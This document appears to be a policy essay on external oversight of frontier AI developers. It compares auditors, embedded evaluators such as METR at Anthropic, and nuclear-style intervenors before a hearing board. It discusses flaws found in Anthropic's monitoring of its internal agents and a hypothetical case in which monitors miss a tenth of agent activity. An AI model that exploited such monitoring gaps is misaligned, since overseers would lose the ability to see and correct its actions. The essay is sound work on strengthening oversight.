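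The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to doing their own testing. There are exceptions, such as when a company searches for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The Commission can act on what evaluators find, and no American federal agency has a comparable power.

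The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, but it may still have had some effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they announced their evaluators.

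### Six differences

The table compares an Illinois auditor, METR's team at Anthropic and an intervenor whose contention an NRC board has admitted.

| | Auditor | Embedded evaluator | Intervenor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The developer | The developer | They put themselves forward, and a board decides whether to admit them |
| What do they see? | Evidence about whether the company follows its framework | Nearly everything the company's own risk assessors see | Public documents, then the other parties' documents on the admitted contention |
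| Must the developer answer? | It must cooperate enough to get an audit | Only as far as it has agreed to | Yes, or it may lose on that issue |
| Does a reasoned decision follow? | An opinion on compliance | A published assessment, with no ruling | A written decision by the board |
| Does it bind the developer? | No | No | Yes, unless the Commission or a court changes it |
| Who can appeal? | Nobody | Nobody, though METR can criticise redactions publicly | The losing party, to the Commission and then a court |

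The evaluator's access matters most when the problem is still unknown, as the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring were, because a hearing board would probably reject a challenge based on a guess. Supporters of inspection are therefore right about how to find faults.

The intervenor's advantages begin once someone has found a fault and the developer disputes how serious it is. An evaluator can publish a warning, but the developer can still release the model. To make that harder, Charnock and colleagues suggest making a named senior employee accountable for the response and having the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt. They would also send serious disputes to the board of directors or a similar body and, if that failed, to the government, but the company would still be judging itself until the government became involved.

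An intervenor can also ask a question the company would prefer to avoid. OpenAI could exclude the adequacy of its safeguards from the Hugging Face investigation because the evaluators took part by agreement. An applicant before the NRC can argue that a contention is out of scope, but a board decides whether it is.

Letting intervenors select themselves also has drawbacks. Some might take part to delay a rival's product or get a cash settlement, which presumably isn't why METR's staff spent three weeks at Anthropic. An evaluator with a reputation to protect also has a reason to report when a safeguard works. Intervenors seldom report this, so a board that heard only from them and the developer could get a poor picture of the overall risk.

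### Putting inspectors' findings before a board

An AI law could let intervenors use what evaluators find, much as the Rockford groups at Byron built on an NRC inspection. Suppose a developer's safety case relies on monitoring all of the developer's internal agents, and an evaluator states in a quarterly report that the monitors miss a tenth of the agents' activity. A petitioner could quote the two documents side by side. The contention would be specific and supported and would show a genuine dispute, even if the petitioner had never entered the developer's building. The developer would then have to show that the missed activity didn't matter, or fix the monitoring. The board could call the evaluator as its own witness, so that the facts would come from someone neither side had hired.

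Developers might tell evaluators less if any of the evaluators' notes could end up in a hearing, and engineers might stop talking to them informally. Charnock and colleagues already expect companies to worry about disclosure, because courts can order evaluators to hand over their records. They give the example of Capital One, which a federal court ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

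Aviation law offers a partial answer. Congress bars people suing for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, so that investigators can speculate about causes without deciding who pays. Courts do accept the investigators' separate factual reports. An AI statute could let intervenors base contentions on an evaluator's factual findings, while keeping staff interviews confidential and barring the use of the evaluator's opinions in damages suits. The developer would still risk losing permission to use the model, but the evaluation wouldn't also give plaintiffs a ready-made argument for damages.

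That protection wouldn't be enough if access remained voluntary. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes, and a company facing a hearing would be tempted to use one. It might also choose a more lenient evaluator next time. If hearings depend on evaluators' reports, the law should guarantee access, and someone other than the developer should pick the evaluator.

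A clean report could cause the opposite problem. The developer would present it as proof that an objection was baseless, and a board might be reluctant to side with a volunteer group over six experts who had spent months inside the company. That reluctance would sometimes be justified, but the board should first check what the evaluators had permission to examine. A report like the one on OpenAI's agents can be accurate and still not address whether the safeguards were adequate. A petitioner could reasonably ask for a hearing on a subject the evaluators had agreed to leave out.

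There are also few evaluators to spare. If all six METR employees at Anthropic spent a month preparing testimony, nobody from METR would be watching the company's agents that month. A board could accept their published report as their testimony and limit questions to a day. It could also let another organisation answer questions about method, as long as someone from the original team confirmed what they had seen.
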